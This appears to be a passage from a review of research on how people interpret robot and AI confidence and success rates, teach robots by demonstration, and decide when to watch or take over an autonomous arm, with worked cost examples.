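The researchers inferred yes-or-no predictions from participants' responses to the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task". They counted agreement as a prediction of success and every other response, including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. By this measure, participants given an accurate estimate did worse than if they had always expected success. That comparison may be misleading, because someone who sees 60% might expect success and still not call themselves confident.

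This coding could account for the whole shortfall. Twelve of the tasks had success rates above one half. If people followed the better rule exactly but answered "neutral" for a third of those twelve, their measured accuracy would drop from 75.9% to about 62%. So people may have understood the rates quite well, or they may have made poor use of them. Asking participants for the chance of success, as suggested earlier, would have shown which.

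### When the rate comes from a similar task

When an owner asks a robot to do a task it hasn't been tested on, the only record available may be for a similar task. In the online study, 84% of people called a similar task's success rate useful, and 79% said the same of the robot's own estimate. Nineteen people wrote that the usefulness of the similar task's rate depended on how similar the tasks were. One would disregard the rate if the task was not similar enough and "just use my gut".

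The last row of the table shows why this information did not help. Three members of the laboratory had watched the videos and matched each task with the one that required the most similar skills from the robot, but the success rates of the matched tasks differed by 30 percentage points on average. A participant who relied on the similar task would have expected the robot to fail with the soup, because it had managed the tea bottle in only one of five attempts, and to succeed with the toaster lever, because it had closed the oven door in four of five.

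Part of that 30-point gap is noise, because most of the rates come from five attempts and the rest from ten or twelve. Even if the robots' true success rate were 66% on every task, so few attempts would produce an average gap of about 20 points. The list therefore shows that an owner can predict very little about a task from a success rate based on five attempts at a similar one, but it does not show that similar tasks are poor predictors of each other in general.

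People extend their trust in a robot from tasks they have watched to tasks that look alike. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people watch a real robot fetch objects or move around a room, and ran a parallel test with a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw two tasks, either both successes or both failures, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the robot with three others. In the household test, trust in an unseen task differed from trust in the observed task by an average of 0.28 points when the two were of the same kind and difficulty, and by 1.78 points when they were of different kinds.

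How far trust carried over also depended on difficulty. After people saw the car succeed at one manoeuvre, their trust in an easier one stayed within 1.25 points of their trust in the one they had seen, compared with 2.43 points for a harder one. People who had seen the car succeed at a difficult manoeuvre trusted it with simpler ones, but not the reverse. The evidence on failures was weaker, but it suggested that distrust spreads more readily to harder tasks.

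This reasoning is sensible when applied to a person, and would be for a robot if tasks that looked easy to people were also easy for the policy. An owner who sees the arm shelve a wine glass would expect it to cope with a mug, but it might not if all its demonstrations used wine glasses. Participants in Soh and colleagues' study judged similarity by features they could see, such as the shape of a can and a bottle. A policy's success can also depend on the camera angle or a difference of a few inches on the counter, as in the tests by Liao and colleagues.

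*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019) found that people also used a robot's behaviour to judge how willing it was to take risks, and that this judgement carried over to other tasks separately from their judgement of its ability. A success rate doesn't measure willingness to take risks either.

### The human generalisation function

The most detailed measurements of how people extend a result to new tasks come from studies of language models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern the human generalisation function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after they have seen its answer to another question x′. The change in belief is

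Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where b(x | f) is the belief before seeing anything.

Their survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. Respondents first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they did not change it. Most people, for example, don't think a right answer about a television comedy has any bearing on arithmetic. To find informative pairs, the researchers trained a small language model on the early responses and used it to choose later questions.

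That small model could also predict whether people would change their minds, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations are therefore regular enough to predict. Mistakes influenced people more than successes did. Over random pairs, the predicted chance that a person would revise their belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. When a language model got an easy question about colours right, people barely changed their expectations about a hard chemistry question, but when it got the easy question wrong, they doubted that it would get the hard one right.

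Vafa and colleagues show why this matters with an example from mathematics. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who tests both may wrongly trust it with all three subjects while correctly restricting the first to arithmetic. If each subject has the same number of questions, the weaker model is then right every time it is used and the stronger one only two-thirds of the time.

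They tested eight language models, all since replaced, for signs of this problem. Their score for each question was

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not, b is the belief that it would, and α sets how much more a wrong answer costs than a missed opportunity. When the two cost the same, GPT-4 scored highest. When α was 99, which suits a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 scored lowest.

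That reversal was small. The scores at α = 99 ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model that scored best. At that setting the score reflects little except how much people doubted that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong, and their doubt was nearly the same for all eight models. The researchers also rescaled the scores in a way that gives a model almost no advantage for making fewer mistakes. The finding supports the narrower conclusion that people were no better at spotting the failures of more capable language models. If the same holds for robots, a capable arm's remaining failures could still surprise its owner.

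### Expecting a machine to find hard what people find hard

To explain these patterns, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans. Failing a task that nearly everyone can do is strong evidence that a person lacks ability, and passing a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. People apply the same logic to AI, even though AI's strengths may be quite different from a person's.

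Participants read school mathematics problems and estimated how likely ChatGPT was to solve them. The version tested solved 82% of the problems, and its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people got that problem wrong. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find harder, although they relied on human difficulty about half as much as when predicting another person's answers. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one.

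A second experiment tested whether experience would correct this. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best strategy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 55% of participants arrived at that strategy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers described it as a "black box", 73% found the best strategy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that a humanlike appearance encourages people to generalise in the wrong way, which would be a concern for humanoid robots.

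Two other studies support the same conclusion. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people partly projected human preferences, including their own, onto an AI when predicting its choices. Participants with more experience of AI showed no sign of predicting better.

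### Carrying expectations from task to task

A home robot may do many tasks with very different success rates. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) recreated this situation with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each of the 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In every round they chose whether to use the assistant, learned whether it was right, and estimated its chance of being right next time.

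People carried their expectations of the assistant from one task to the next. If one person's estimate at the end of a task was 10 points higher than another's, their estimate at the start of the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the assistant was 90% accurate would therefore start the grammar task expecting roughly 10 points more from it than someone who believed it was 60% accurate, even though its grammar was poor.

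The researchers treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. All three tasks seemed to come from a single system, and a person who knows nothing about how its abilities are connected has some reason to think that a system good at one task is good at another. Whether a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much depends on how strongly a real system's abilities are correlated, which the experiment could not show because the researchers set the accuracy levels themselves.

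Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would require. When Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same data in *The Belief Update Gate*, they found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback, while those that did change moved, on average, by close to the Bayesian amount. The shortfall therefore came mainly from people leaving their estimates unchanged, rather than from many small adjustments.

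People may give the same answer twice even if they have changed their minds, as the researchers point out, because they may round their answers or not bother to move a slider by two points. Unchanged answers still matter to anyone who wants to know whether a robot's owner has learned from a failure. The owner may give the same estimate before and after seeing a cup break, and an average over many owners would not show how many had kept the same estimate.

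### Learning the robot's rule instead of its success rate

An owner who knew the rule behind the robot's choices would not need to extrapolate from its success rate. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried to teach people such rules with two grid games. In one, a taxi robot delivers a package. It loses one point for every move and more for driving through mud, and regains some points by passing a recharge station. In the other, a robot walks to a destination and can pick up a skateboard that reduces the points it loses on each later move. Yellow squares stood for mud and green shapes for recharge stations, so people could not rely on what they knew about real taxis.

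The robot always takes the path with the best total score, so its policy follows from the weights in that score. The coffee-carrying arm tried to infer such weights from a person, but here the person has to infer the robot's weights by watching it. Someone who thinks crossing mud lowers the score by less than two ordinary moves do will expect the taxi to cut through, when it actually goes around.

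All 39 participants watched the same demonstrations and took the same practice tests on new grids, with corrections when they were wrong. The tests differed between three groups:

- 14 people drew the path they expected the robot to take.
- 13 people drew the path and explained their reasoning.
- 12 people saw a wrong path, explained the mistake, and then drew and explained the right one.

The wrong paths came from the most common mistakes in an earlier study. Mathematics teachers use the same technique, and correcting a flawed solution seems to help pupils remember the method for longer.

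Immediately afterwards, everyone predicted the robot's path on unseen grids, and 30 people returned a day or so later to do so again. Narayan counted the correct paths and measured how many points each person's path fell short of the best one. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure in either test, and the results supported none of the study's six hypotheses. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the other group got slightly worse. This difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.59 for correct paths), though Narayan presents it as better retention in the thesis's abstract. The trend is even harder to interpret because five of the 13 people who had only explained their reasoning did not return.

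With about a dozen people per group, the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 per group. Of the 25 people who gave written explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about trade-offs, such as whether a recharge station was worth the detour. They generally predicted the robot's behaviour better than people who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the goal, although those groups had at most four members each.

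Even a clear success here would not have shown that people can learn the policy of a kitchen arm. A few fixed penalties determine how the grid robots behave, so a person who works them out can predict the robot on any map. A policy that turns camera images into movements has no comparable list for its owner to work out, and its failures often come from limited ability rather than from its preferences.

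### Whether owners need to know how a robot fails

Descriptions of failures are a more modest way to tell people what to expect. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that evaluations of robot foundation models routinely describe both the most common failure and the worst. Of their participants, 63% found the robot's estimate of its likely failure useful, and 71% found information about a past failure at a similar task useful. In answers to an open question, many also asked how often the robot failed, in what ways, how badly it could fail and whether it could recover.

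The researchers then questioned 14 people in the lobby of a university building, where a robot arm was repeatedly placing soup cans on a shelf. It usually succeeded, but sometimes it closed its gripper above the can, pushed the can into the shelf or dropped it. Most people rated all four kinds of information useful, and the ratings did not differ significantly from one kind to another. Their concerns were more concrete than those of the online group. One wanted to know whether a failure would damage anything or hurt anyone, and another pictured a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. The researchers did not ask them to predict the next attempt, so we can't tell from this study whether seeing real failures helps people make such predictions.

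In the online study, however, failure descriptions raised neither people's comfort nor the accuracy of their predictions. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are useless. Comfort is the wrong goal, because someone who learns that the robot may push a pot off the stove should feel less comfortable. The accuracy measure covered only whether the robot would succeed, and people can't infer from "it may drop the lid" how often that happens.

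Any benefit should appear in what people do. In the earlier example, watching an attempt took the owner 1 unit of effort, and a broken cup counted as a loss of 10 units. Both the soup and the pot have a 20% chance of failure. If a stalled soup can takes 2 units of effort to sort out, the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units, and the owner should leave. If the pot's failure is a loss of 10 units, the expected loss is 2 units, and the owner should stay. The success rate is identical, so the owner needs the description of the failure to decide which attempt to watch.

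Sheidlower and colleagues did not measure this kind of choice, so the case for failure descriptions rests on that reasoning and on people saying they want them. Such descriptions could also mislead an owner, who may read about the one failure on record and be ready to catch a falling lid but unprepared for a different mistake. Owners may also give too much weight to failures that look foolish to people. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents answers that other parents had rated equally useless. When the answers misunderstood the question in a way no person would, parents' belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more than when the misunderstanding was a natural one. A report that the robot reached for the wrong object when asked for the tea could similarly put an owner off tasks that the robot does well.

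## Teaching a robot without knowing what it has learned

If a robot arm keeps dropping a guest's cup, its owner can give it another demonstration. To teach it well, the owner has to demonstrate something the arm can't already do, and stop once it can manage the rest alone. Both decisions depend on knowing what the arm has learned, which the owner can't see.

### Stopping too early or too late

Suppose the owner wants the arm to shelve cups from 100 positions on the counter, and it can already do so from 60. If the owner thinks it can manage 95, they will probably stop teaching, leaving 40 positions where it fails. If they think it can manage only 30, they may demonstrate from a position it already handles. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, formally define both mistakes. They attribute the untaught positions to overestimating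 the learner, and the redundant demonstrations to underestimating how much it gains from each example.

They score a teacher by efficiency, which is the share of the task that the robot can do divided by the number of demonstrations. In their first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot arm through a maze by hand, so that it could learn to reach the goal from any of 140 starting points. Without feedback, people tended to give too few demonstrations, and only seven achieved reasonably good results. When they could see a picture after each demonstration, with the robot's successful paths in green and its failures in red, everyone got the robot close to full coverage. Median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. (The paper calls this an improvement of about 180%, but the second figure is about 1.8 times the first, an increase of 76%.)

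A robot can't draw all its paths for a more complicated task, so the teacher has to watch it try a few. In the second experiment, 36 people at a horticultural company taught a larger arm to pick a plant from any of 100 places in a tray and drop it in a bin. Each attempt took the robot about 25 seconds. The researchers divided the teachers into four groups of nine and gave each teacher three sessions:

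| What the robot showed during teaching | Mean efficiency | Places left untaught | Redundant demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 499 | 54 |
| The plant just demonstrated | 13.9% | 619 | 51 |
| Plants that the teacher chose | 15.3% | 485 | 39 |
| The four corners and the centre of the tray | 23.5% | 827 | 6 |

Watching the robot repeat the last demonstration didn't help significantly, because it didn't show how the robot would handle other plants. In the same way, an owner who tests the kitchen arm with the same mug in the same place would learn little about how it handles anything else. Letting people choose the tests didn't help much either.

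The fixed tests nearly eliminated redundant demonstrations and gave the highest efficiency, but they left the most places untaught. If the counts cover all nine people's three sessions (2,700 places per group), the robot failed at about 31% of places after the fixed tests and 18% after no feedback. Teachers who stop early can still score high on efficiency. One demonstration that covers 30% of the tray scores 30%, while four that together cover all of it score 25%. The five tests took about two minutes after every demonstration, in sessions limited to 15 minutes, so some teachers may have run out of time. Others may have seen a few successes and decided that the robot was ready.

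### How a demonstration changes the robot's belief

Some robots learn what a person wants by keeping a probability for each possible set of preferences. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, studied a robot of this kind that learned to sort objects into bins. After each example, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ p(a | s, θ) b(θ)

Here θ is a possible set of preferences, b(θ) is the robot's belief in it before the example, and b′(θ) is its belief afterwards. The state s describes the objects and bins, and a is the bin that the person chose. The symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The term p(a | s, θ) is the chance that a person with preferences θ would choose that bin. The robot assumes that people usually pick the best option but sometimes don't:

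p(a | s, θ) ∝ e^(βQ)

where Q is the value of the choice under those preferences and β sets how reliably people pick the best one.

To work through an update by hand, suppose there are three bins, one of them round and one square, and the robot considers only two rules: each object goes in the nearest bin, or each object goes in the bin of the same shape. The robot starts 90% sure of the nearest-bin rule. It assumes a person follows their rule 80% of the time and picks each of the other two bins 10% of the time. The person takes a ball lying beside the square bin and puts it in the round one.

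- Nearest bin: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- Same shape: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

These add up to 0.17, so the robot's belief in the same-shape rule is now 0.08 / 0.17, or 47%. A second ball from beside the square bin raises it to 88%.

If the person had chosen a ball lying beside the round bin, both rules would have predicted the same choice. The robot would have multiplied its belief in each rule by 0.8, and rescaling would have returned both beliefs to their previous values. The demonstration would have been redundant, even though the person sorted the ball correctly.

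A teacher who understands this arithmetic can still misjudge the robot if they are wrong about its starting probabilities. Someone who thinks the robot started by treating the rules as equally likely would expect it to give the right one a probability of 89% after the first ball, when it gives only 47%.

### Showing where the robot expects an object to go

Huang and colleagues had the robot respond while the person was still teaching. When the person picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin where it expects the object to go, for example by looking at it. Its speed is proportional to the probability that it gives to that bin, much as the robots described earlier slowed down when they were unsure. In the example, its response to a ball beside the square bin would change like this:

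| | Belief in same-shape rule | Bin the robot indicates | Speed, as a share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 10% | square (wrong) | 73% |
| After one ball | 47% | square (wrong) | 47% |
| After two balls | 88% | round (right) | 71% |

The first ball changes the robot's belief a great deal, but the robot still indicates the wrong bin. Only its slower movement shows that it has learned something. A teacher who doesn't notice the change in speed may conclude that the demonstration had no effect.

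Huang and colleagues first tested the idea with simulated teachers and learners. The learner either started with a biased belief, ignored one feature of the objects, or learned separate preferences for each bin. Without feedback, teachers substantially overestimated how well it was doing. This was partly due to the simulation's design, in which teachers knew how the learner updated its beliefs but started by assuming, or thinking it most likely, that it had no bias and considered every feature. With feedback, they could usually track its performance accurately. Their teaching became more effective only when the learner had a biased belief, because in the other cases it couldn't learn the task whatever they showed it.

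The researchers then asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects arranged in two rings around three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Everyone taught once without feedback and then once with it. In the feedback round, the character moved to the bin it expected and said it thought the object belonged there. After teaching, people rated how well it had learned each rule, and the researchers compared the ratings with its actual performance.

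The effect of feedback depended on the learner:

- **Biased towards the nearest bin.** People gave more examples from the outer ring, where the character was going wrong, and it ended up performing better.
- **No initial bias.** The character performed no better, but people's ratings of what it had learned became more accurate.
- **Unable to consider shape.** People recognised more often that it hadn't learned the outer-ring rule. But they also gave more examples than they had without feedback, and its final performance was worse.

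Feedback can therefore make people stop teaching too late. When people saw the character repeat a mistake, they kept trying to correct it before realising that they couldn't. The owner of a kitchen arm whose camera can't distinguish glass from plastic might do the same.

When the learner had no initial bias, feedback made people more confident that it had learned the rules, and their ratings moved closer to its actual performance. They must therefore have been underestimating it before they got feedback. Without feedback, people seem to have been unsure how well the character had learned, so they overestimated one that couldn't learn and underestimated one that could.

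One group saw the character move at a fixed speed, which showed the bin it had chosen but not how sure it was. These people taught about as well as those who saw the speed vary, but they tended to overestimate how well the character had learned the outer-ring rule. They also found it easier to know when to stop teaching and were happier to teach the character again. Removing the confidence signal may have made teaching feel simpler but left people with a less accurate idea of what the character had learned.

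### When the robot only turns its head

In the third test, 17 university students taught a PR2, a large two-armed robot, to sort real objects by the same rules. The robot had the bias towards the nearest bin. Again, people taught first without feedback and then with it, but this time the robot's only feedback was to turn its head towards the bin it expected, and the researchers didn't explain why it did this.

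Nine of the 17 participants realised that the robot's gaze was related to what it believed about the sorting rule. The other eight thought it was looking at where the object had come from or acknowledging what they had shown it. When the robot looked down at the bin in front of it, the movement resembled a nod, so a teacher could take a wrong guess as a sign that the robot had understood.

The robot performed better in the second round for the nine people who understood its gaze. They gave it more examples from the outer ring, and their ratings of how well it knew the inner-ring rule became more accurate. Their ratings for the outer-ring rule, which was hard for the robot to learn, didn't improve significantly. None of these measures improved among the other eight people.

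Nine people are too few to show how large the benefit would be, and they weren't a random group. Someone who works out what a robot's gaze means may also be a better teacher. Practice could have helped in the second round too, although the eight who misunderstood the gaze had the same practice and didn't improve. Huang and colleagues recommend treating these results as trends.

The eight who misunderstood still said the gaze made it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. Like the hospital staff described earlier, they felt more confident, but their judgments of the robot were not measurably better.

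Hardly anyone noticed that the robot turned its head at different speeds. In the example above, speed was the only sign that the robot had learned anything from the first ball, so most people would have missed it.

### What a robot's questions reveal

A robot can also learn by showing a person two possible movements and asking which one they prefer. The person will draw conclusions from these questions about what the robot hasn't learned, whether or not its designer intended this.

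Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot arm that puts away dishes. It has already learned to stack them, but not how high to carry them. To learn as much as possible from one answer, it might ask a person to choose between a movement that carries the dishes low and stacks them and one that carries them high and doesn't stack them. The arm learns about height from the person's choice. But because only one movement stacks the dishes, the person may think the arm hasn't learned to stack them.

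The arm could avoid this by showing two movements that both stack the dishes while varying in height. But if each movement is high for part of the way and low for the rest, with the same average height, the person's choice teaches it nothing. The researchers therefore had the robot choose the question with the highest score on

information gained + λ × the person's belief in the right picture

where λ sets how much weight the robot gives to being understood. To estimate the second part, the robot assumes that people look at the average and the spread of each feature across the movements. If both movements stack the dishes, people will think that the robot is sure about stacking, and if the heights differ, they will think it is unsure about height.

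In simulations, when the robot chose questions only to gain information, the simulated people found out no more about what it had learned than they did from random questions. When it chose questions only to reveal what it had learned, it learned about as slowly as it did with random ones. Choosing questions for both purposes avoided most of both problems. However, the simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the robot assumed, so the test with real people mattered more.

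Ten people taught a real robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. The arm needed to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to use, and whether to place the cup at the front or the back. The researchers had secretly prevented it from learning which cup the person wanted. After 12 questions, people rated from 1 to 7 how well it had learned each of the three preferences.

When the robot chose questions only for information, people's ratings stayed near the middle of the scale for all three preferences. They didn't notice that the robot had failed to learn which cup to pick up, and they weren't sure it had learned the other two preferences. When it chose questions for both purposes, they recognised that it knew the shelf and the position but not the cup.

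The same ten people also taught the arm to stack dishes, this time with nothing to stop it learning. After each question, up to a limit of 12, they could declare the robot ready to work by itself. The robot usually knew enough after two to four questions. When it chose questions only for information, people answered all 12 and never declared it ready. When it chose questions for both purposes, they generally let it start after about six.

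The dish-stacking result alone could simply mean that the revealing questions made people more trusting. Since the robot always became ready, anyone who trusted it sooner would have done better. The cup task makes this explanation less likely, because people had to recognise something the robot hadn't learned. But ten people is a small group, and the researchers chose the level of performance that counted as "ready".

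If a robot often asks for help, its owner may take each question as a sign that the robot has learned very little, even if the question is about one remaining detail.

### Why teachers make opposite mistakes

Teachers who received no feedback in simulations by Huang and colleagues thought that the robot had learned more than it had, while people who answered a robot's questions in the study by Habibian and colleagues thought that it had learned less. Much of this difference probably comes from what the teachers could see. A teacher who gets no response can easily assume that the robot learned what they intended to show. When the robot keeps asking questions that vary everything at once, the teacher thinks it is unsure about everything, including things it is sure of.

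No experiment described here compared, on the same task, a silent robot with one that asks questions, and the online results show that people can also underestimate a silent learner. It would therefore be wrong to assume that inexperienced teachers always trust robots too much, or always too little. Someone who guides the kitchen arm through six demonstrations may stop too soon if it stays silent, but may refuse to let it start work if it asks six badly chosen questions.

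Phaijit, Sammut and Johal (2023), in *User Interface Interventions for Improving Robot Learning from Demonstration*, propose asking the teacher, at several points during teaching, whether the robot could now do each of a set of tasks. A teacher who wrongly says yes may stop too early and let the robot make mistakes, while one who wrongly says no may waste time on unnecessary demonstrations. A study that records only the average accuracy of teachers' judgements would miss this difference.

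In one study, 30 people taught a virtual robot arm to sort objects into two bins by colour and shape. One group saw nothing about what the robot had learned. Another saw its decision tree, a diagram of the checks it would make on an object before choosing a bin. The third saw a label on each object showing whether they had demonstrated one like it.

| | No feedback | Decision tree | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
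| Score for predicting what the robot could sort (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Demonstrations needed | 14.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 |

The score combines both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show whether people without feedback tended to overestimate or underestimate the robot. The large improvement may also be specific to this task. The 18 objects included two of each of nine combinations of shape and colour, and the researchers didn't tell people about the duplicates. With either kind of feedback, people needed about one demonstration for each combination. The labels may have helped mainly by keeping a record of what people had already shown the robot, without teaching them how it generalises.

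The decision tree showed how the robot would generalise because it was the robot's complete rule. The kitchen arm has no way to display such a rule. Even in this simple task, Phaijit and colleagues found that many people didn't understand decision trees before someone explained them.

### Showing confidence during a correction

People can also teach a robot by correcting its movements while it works. In a case study in the 2023 review by Habibian and colleagues, 12 people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair this way. The arm had learned from only a few examples beforehand, so it sometimes reached for the wrong leg or put a leg in the wrong place.

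The robot judged its confidence by how closely several policies agreed, the ensemble method described earlier. Each person taught it in three ways:

- They watched only its movements.
- They also saw a screen with coloured spheres marking where the robot planned to go. A green sphere meant that it was confident and a red one that it was unsure.
- They saw its planned positions through an augmented-reality headset, which overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view. An inflatable wristband squeezed their wrist when it approached a position that it was unsure about.

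When people saw only the robot's movements, 35% of the time they misread which leg it was trying to attach. For example, they might see it reach for the leg on the left and "correct" it by moving it to the one on the right. They never made this mistake with either display. The robot also learned to place the legs more accurately when people had a display, and most accurately when they used the headset and wristband.

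The case study supports showing a teacher what the robot is about to do, but it doesn't establish that showing the robot's confidence helped. Both displays gave the planned position and the confidence together, and a person can tell which leg the robot is going for from the position alone. Testing whether showing confidence helps would require another condition that shows the positions without the colours or squeezes.

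People's preferences also differed from the robot's results. They rated the screen highest overall, and several complained that the headset was heavy and uncomfortable. But some disliked looking away from the robot to see the screen. In a kitchen, the owner would also have to look away while holding the robot's arm with a cup in its gripper.

### Guiding teachers to the places where the robot fails

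Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used an augmented-reality headset to show people which examples a robot needed next (*How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*). In a task based on Sena and Howard's, 24 participants used a joystick to teach a robot arm to move through a maze from anywhere in a starting zone.

People first gave as many demonstrations as they thought necessary. In three training rounds, the headset then showed them either a map of the robot's uncertainty or only the most uncertain point, where they gave the next demonstration. Afterwards, they taught the same task without the headset, followed by a new task in which the maze ran in the opposite direction.

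Before training, people gave a median of six or seven demonstrations, depending on the group. Afterwards they gave a median of four on both tasks, with similar success across the zone. The map and the single point gave similar results, so people didn't seem to need the full map to teach more efficiently.

The uncertainty shown in the headset came from testing the policy throughout the zone. The software measured how far each path ended from the goal, how much of it hit an obstacle and how much left the workspace. The display was therefore closer to a map of failures than a prediction of them. This works in a maze, where the software can check every path without moving the arm. A kitchen arm would have to shelve real cups to produce such a map. Otherwise, it would have to use one of the less direct estimates described earlier.

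The training may also have taught people a shortcut. One participant said they didn't need many points "as long as I pick the four corners of the rectangular area". The new task also used a rectangular zone, so the shortcut worked there too. It wouldn't help an owner choose between a wine glass and a cup without a handle as the next example, because different kinds of cup have no obvious corners.

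Eight of the 24 teachers thought they had done worse after training, although they had taught more efficiently. One had given 16 demonstrations before training and only four afterwards, and wasn't sure that four had covered enough of the zone. Without the headset, these teachers couldn't see that fewer demonstrations had been enough, so at home they might well go back to giving more than they needed to.

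Sakr and colleagues note that their participants gave too many demonstrations at first, while Sena and Howard's tended to give too few in a similar maze with the same learning method. The later study used a joystick instead of guiding the arm by hand, a larger maze and younger participants, any of which could have affected the result. Telling every novice to give more demonstrations, or fewer, would help some and hinder others.

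### What recent training systems teach

Two 2026 studies also used augmented reality to improve people's teaching, but focused on how people move the robot. In *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) displayed an arm's physical limits while people guided it by hand. The display warned them when a joint was near its limit, when the arm might hit itself, and when its position would make further movement difficult.

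Thirty-six people first taught the arm to insert a block. Some received feedback as they moved the arm, some only afterwards, and some at both times. Everyone then taught it to pour a drink, this time without feedback. Real-time feedback made demonstrations quicker, helped people complete more of them and made the work feel less demanding. These benefits carried over to the pouring task, which suggests that people had learned something about how the arm moves.

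Practice alone can improve teaching, but everyone who practised in the study by Sakr and colleagues also had guidance. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) is designed to separate the effects of practice and guidance. Its 20 novices all use the same headset and give the same number of demonstrations, but only some see cues about the arm's path, angle of contact and speed. They all then teach without cues, including on objects they haven't practised with, so any advantage for the guided group should come from the cues they saw earlier.

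Neither system shows people what the robot has already learned. A teacher could give smooth demonstrations that stay within every joint limit but use only mugs that the arm can already shelve.

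## How misread confidence changes monitoring and takeover

After the last demonstration, the arm works without anyone guiding it, and the owner must again decide before each attempt whether to stay and watch. Misreading the display does harm here only if it changes what the owner does. Most experiments on this question use remote-controlled robots, aircraft or automated cars, which a person supervises and can take over.

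### A rule for when to watch

The decision depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the attempt succeeds
- L, the loss if it fails with nobody watching
- e, the share of that loss that watching averts
- c, the cost of watching

Watching is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × e × L > c

The left side is the average loss that watching prevents. In the earlier cup example, L was 10 and both e and c were 1, so the threshold was 90%. Suppose the guest has left a good glass instead. Breaking it counts as a loss of 40, watching prevents 80% of that loss, and watching costs 2. The owner should then watch if (1 − p) × 32 exceeds 2, or equivalently if p is below 93.75%.

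If the display correctly shows 90%, watching saves 3.2 units on average and costs 2, so the owner should stay. An owner who reads the 90% as 98% expects to save only 0.64 units and leaves. One who reads it as 76% expects to save 7.68 and stays, which is the right choice for the wrong reason. Here are those two cases with three others:

| Actual chance of success | Owner's reading | What the owner does | Better choice | Average cost of the misreading |
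|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | leaves | watch | 1.2 |
| 90% | 76% | watches | watch | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | watches | watch | 0 |
| 93% | 95% | leaves | watch | 0.24 |
| 97% | 90% | watches | leave | 1.04 |

Misreading 70% as 90% does no harm because the owner's decision stays the same. Misreading 93% as 95% changes the decision, but the loss is small because watching and leaving are almost equally good near the threshold. Losses are large when failure is likely and the owner thinks it is very unlikely. For example, an owner who reads 70% as 95% and leaves loses 7.6 units on average.

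Owners can also half-watch from the doorway. If that averts half of the loss and costs 0.8, it is the best option when p is between 90% and 96%. Watching closely is better below that range, and leaving is better above it. A misreading can now cross either of two thresholds, but crossing only one has a smaller effect than switching between full attention and none.

People can misjudge e as well as p. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes a simulated robot that people could either steer to a goal or leave to drive itself there. Debris threw the robot off course only when it was driving itself, so taking over removed that risk. Driving into a crater ended the task in either mode, so taking over helped only if the person saw the crater and steered around it. In the kitchen, a glass that slips from a metre up hits the floor in less than half a second.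 If the owner is standing too far away to catch it, e may be only 0.05. Watching could then never save more than the 2 units it takes, however the owner reads the display.

### Switching a robot in and out of autonomy

Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, recorded when people took control from a robot whose reliability changed. Participants guided a real robot through a slalom course while doing a secondary task. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to sharing the driving. In some runs, the robot's autonomous driving became unreliable for a stretch. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the number of errors so far and the penalty.

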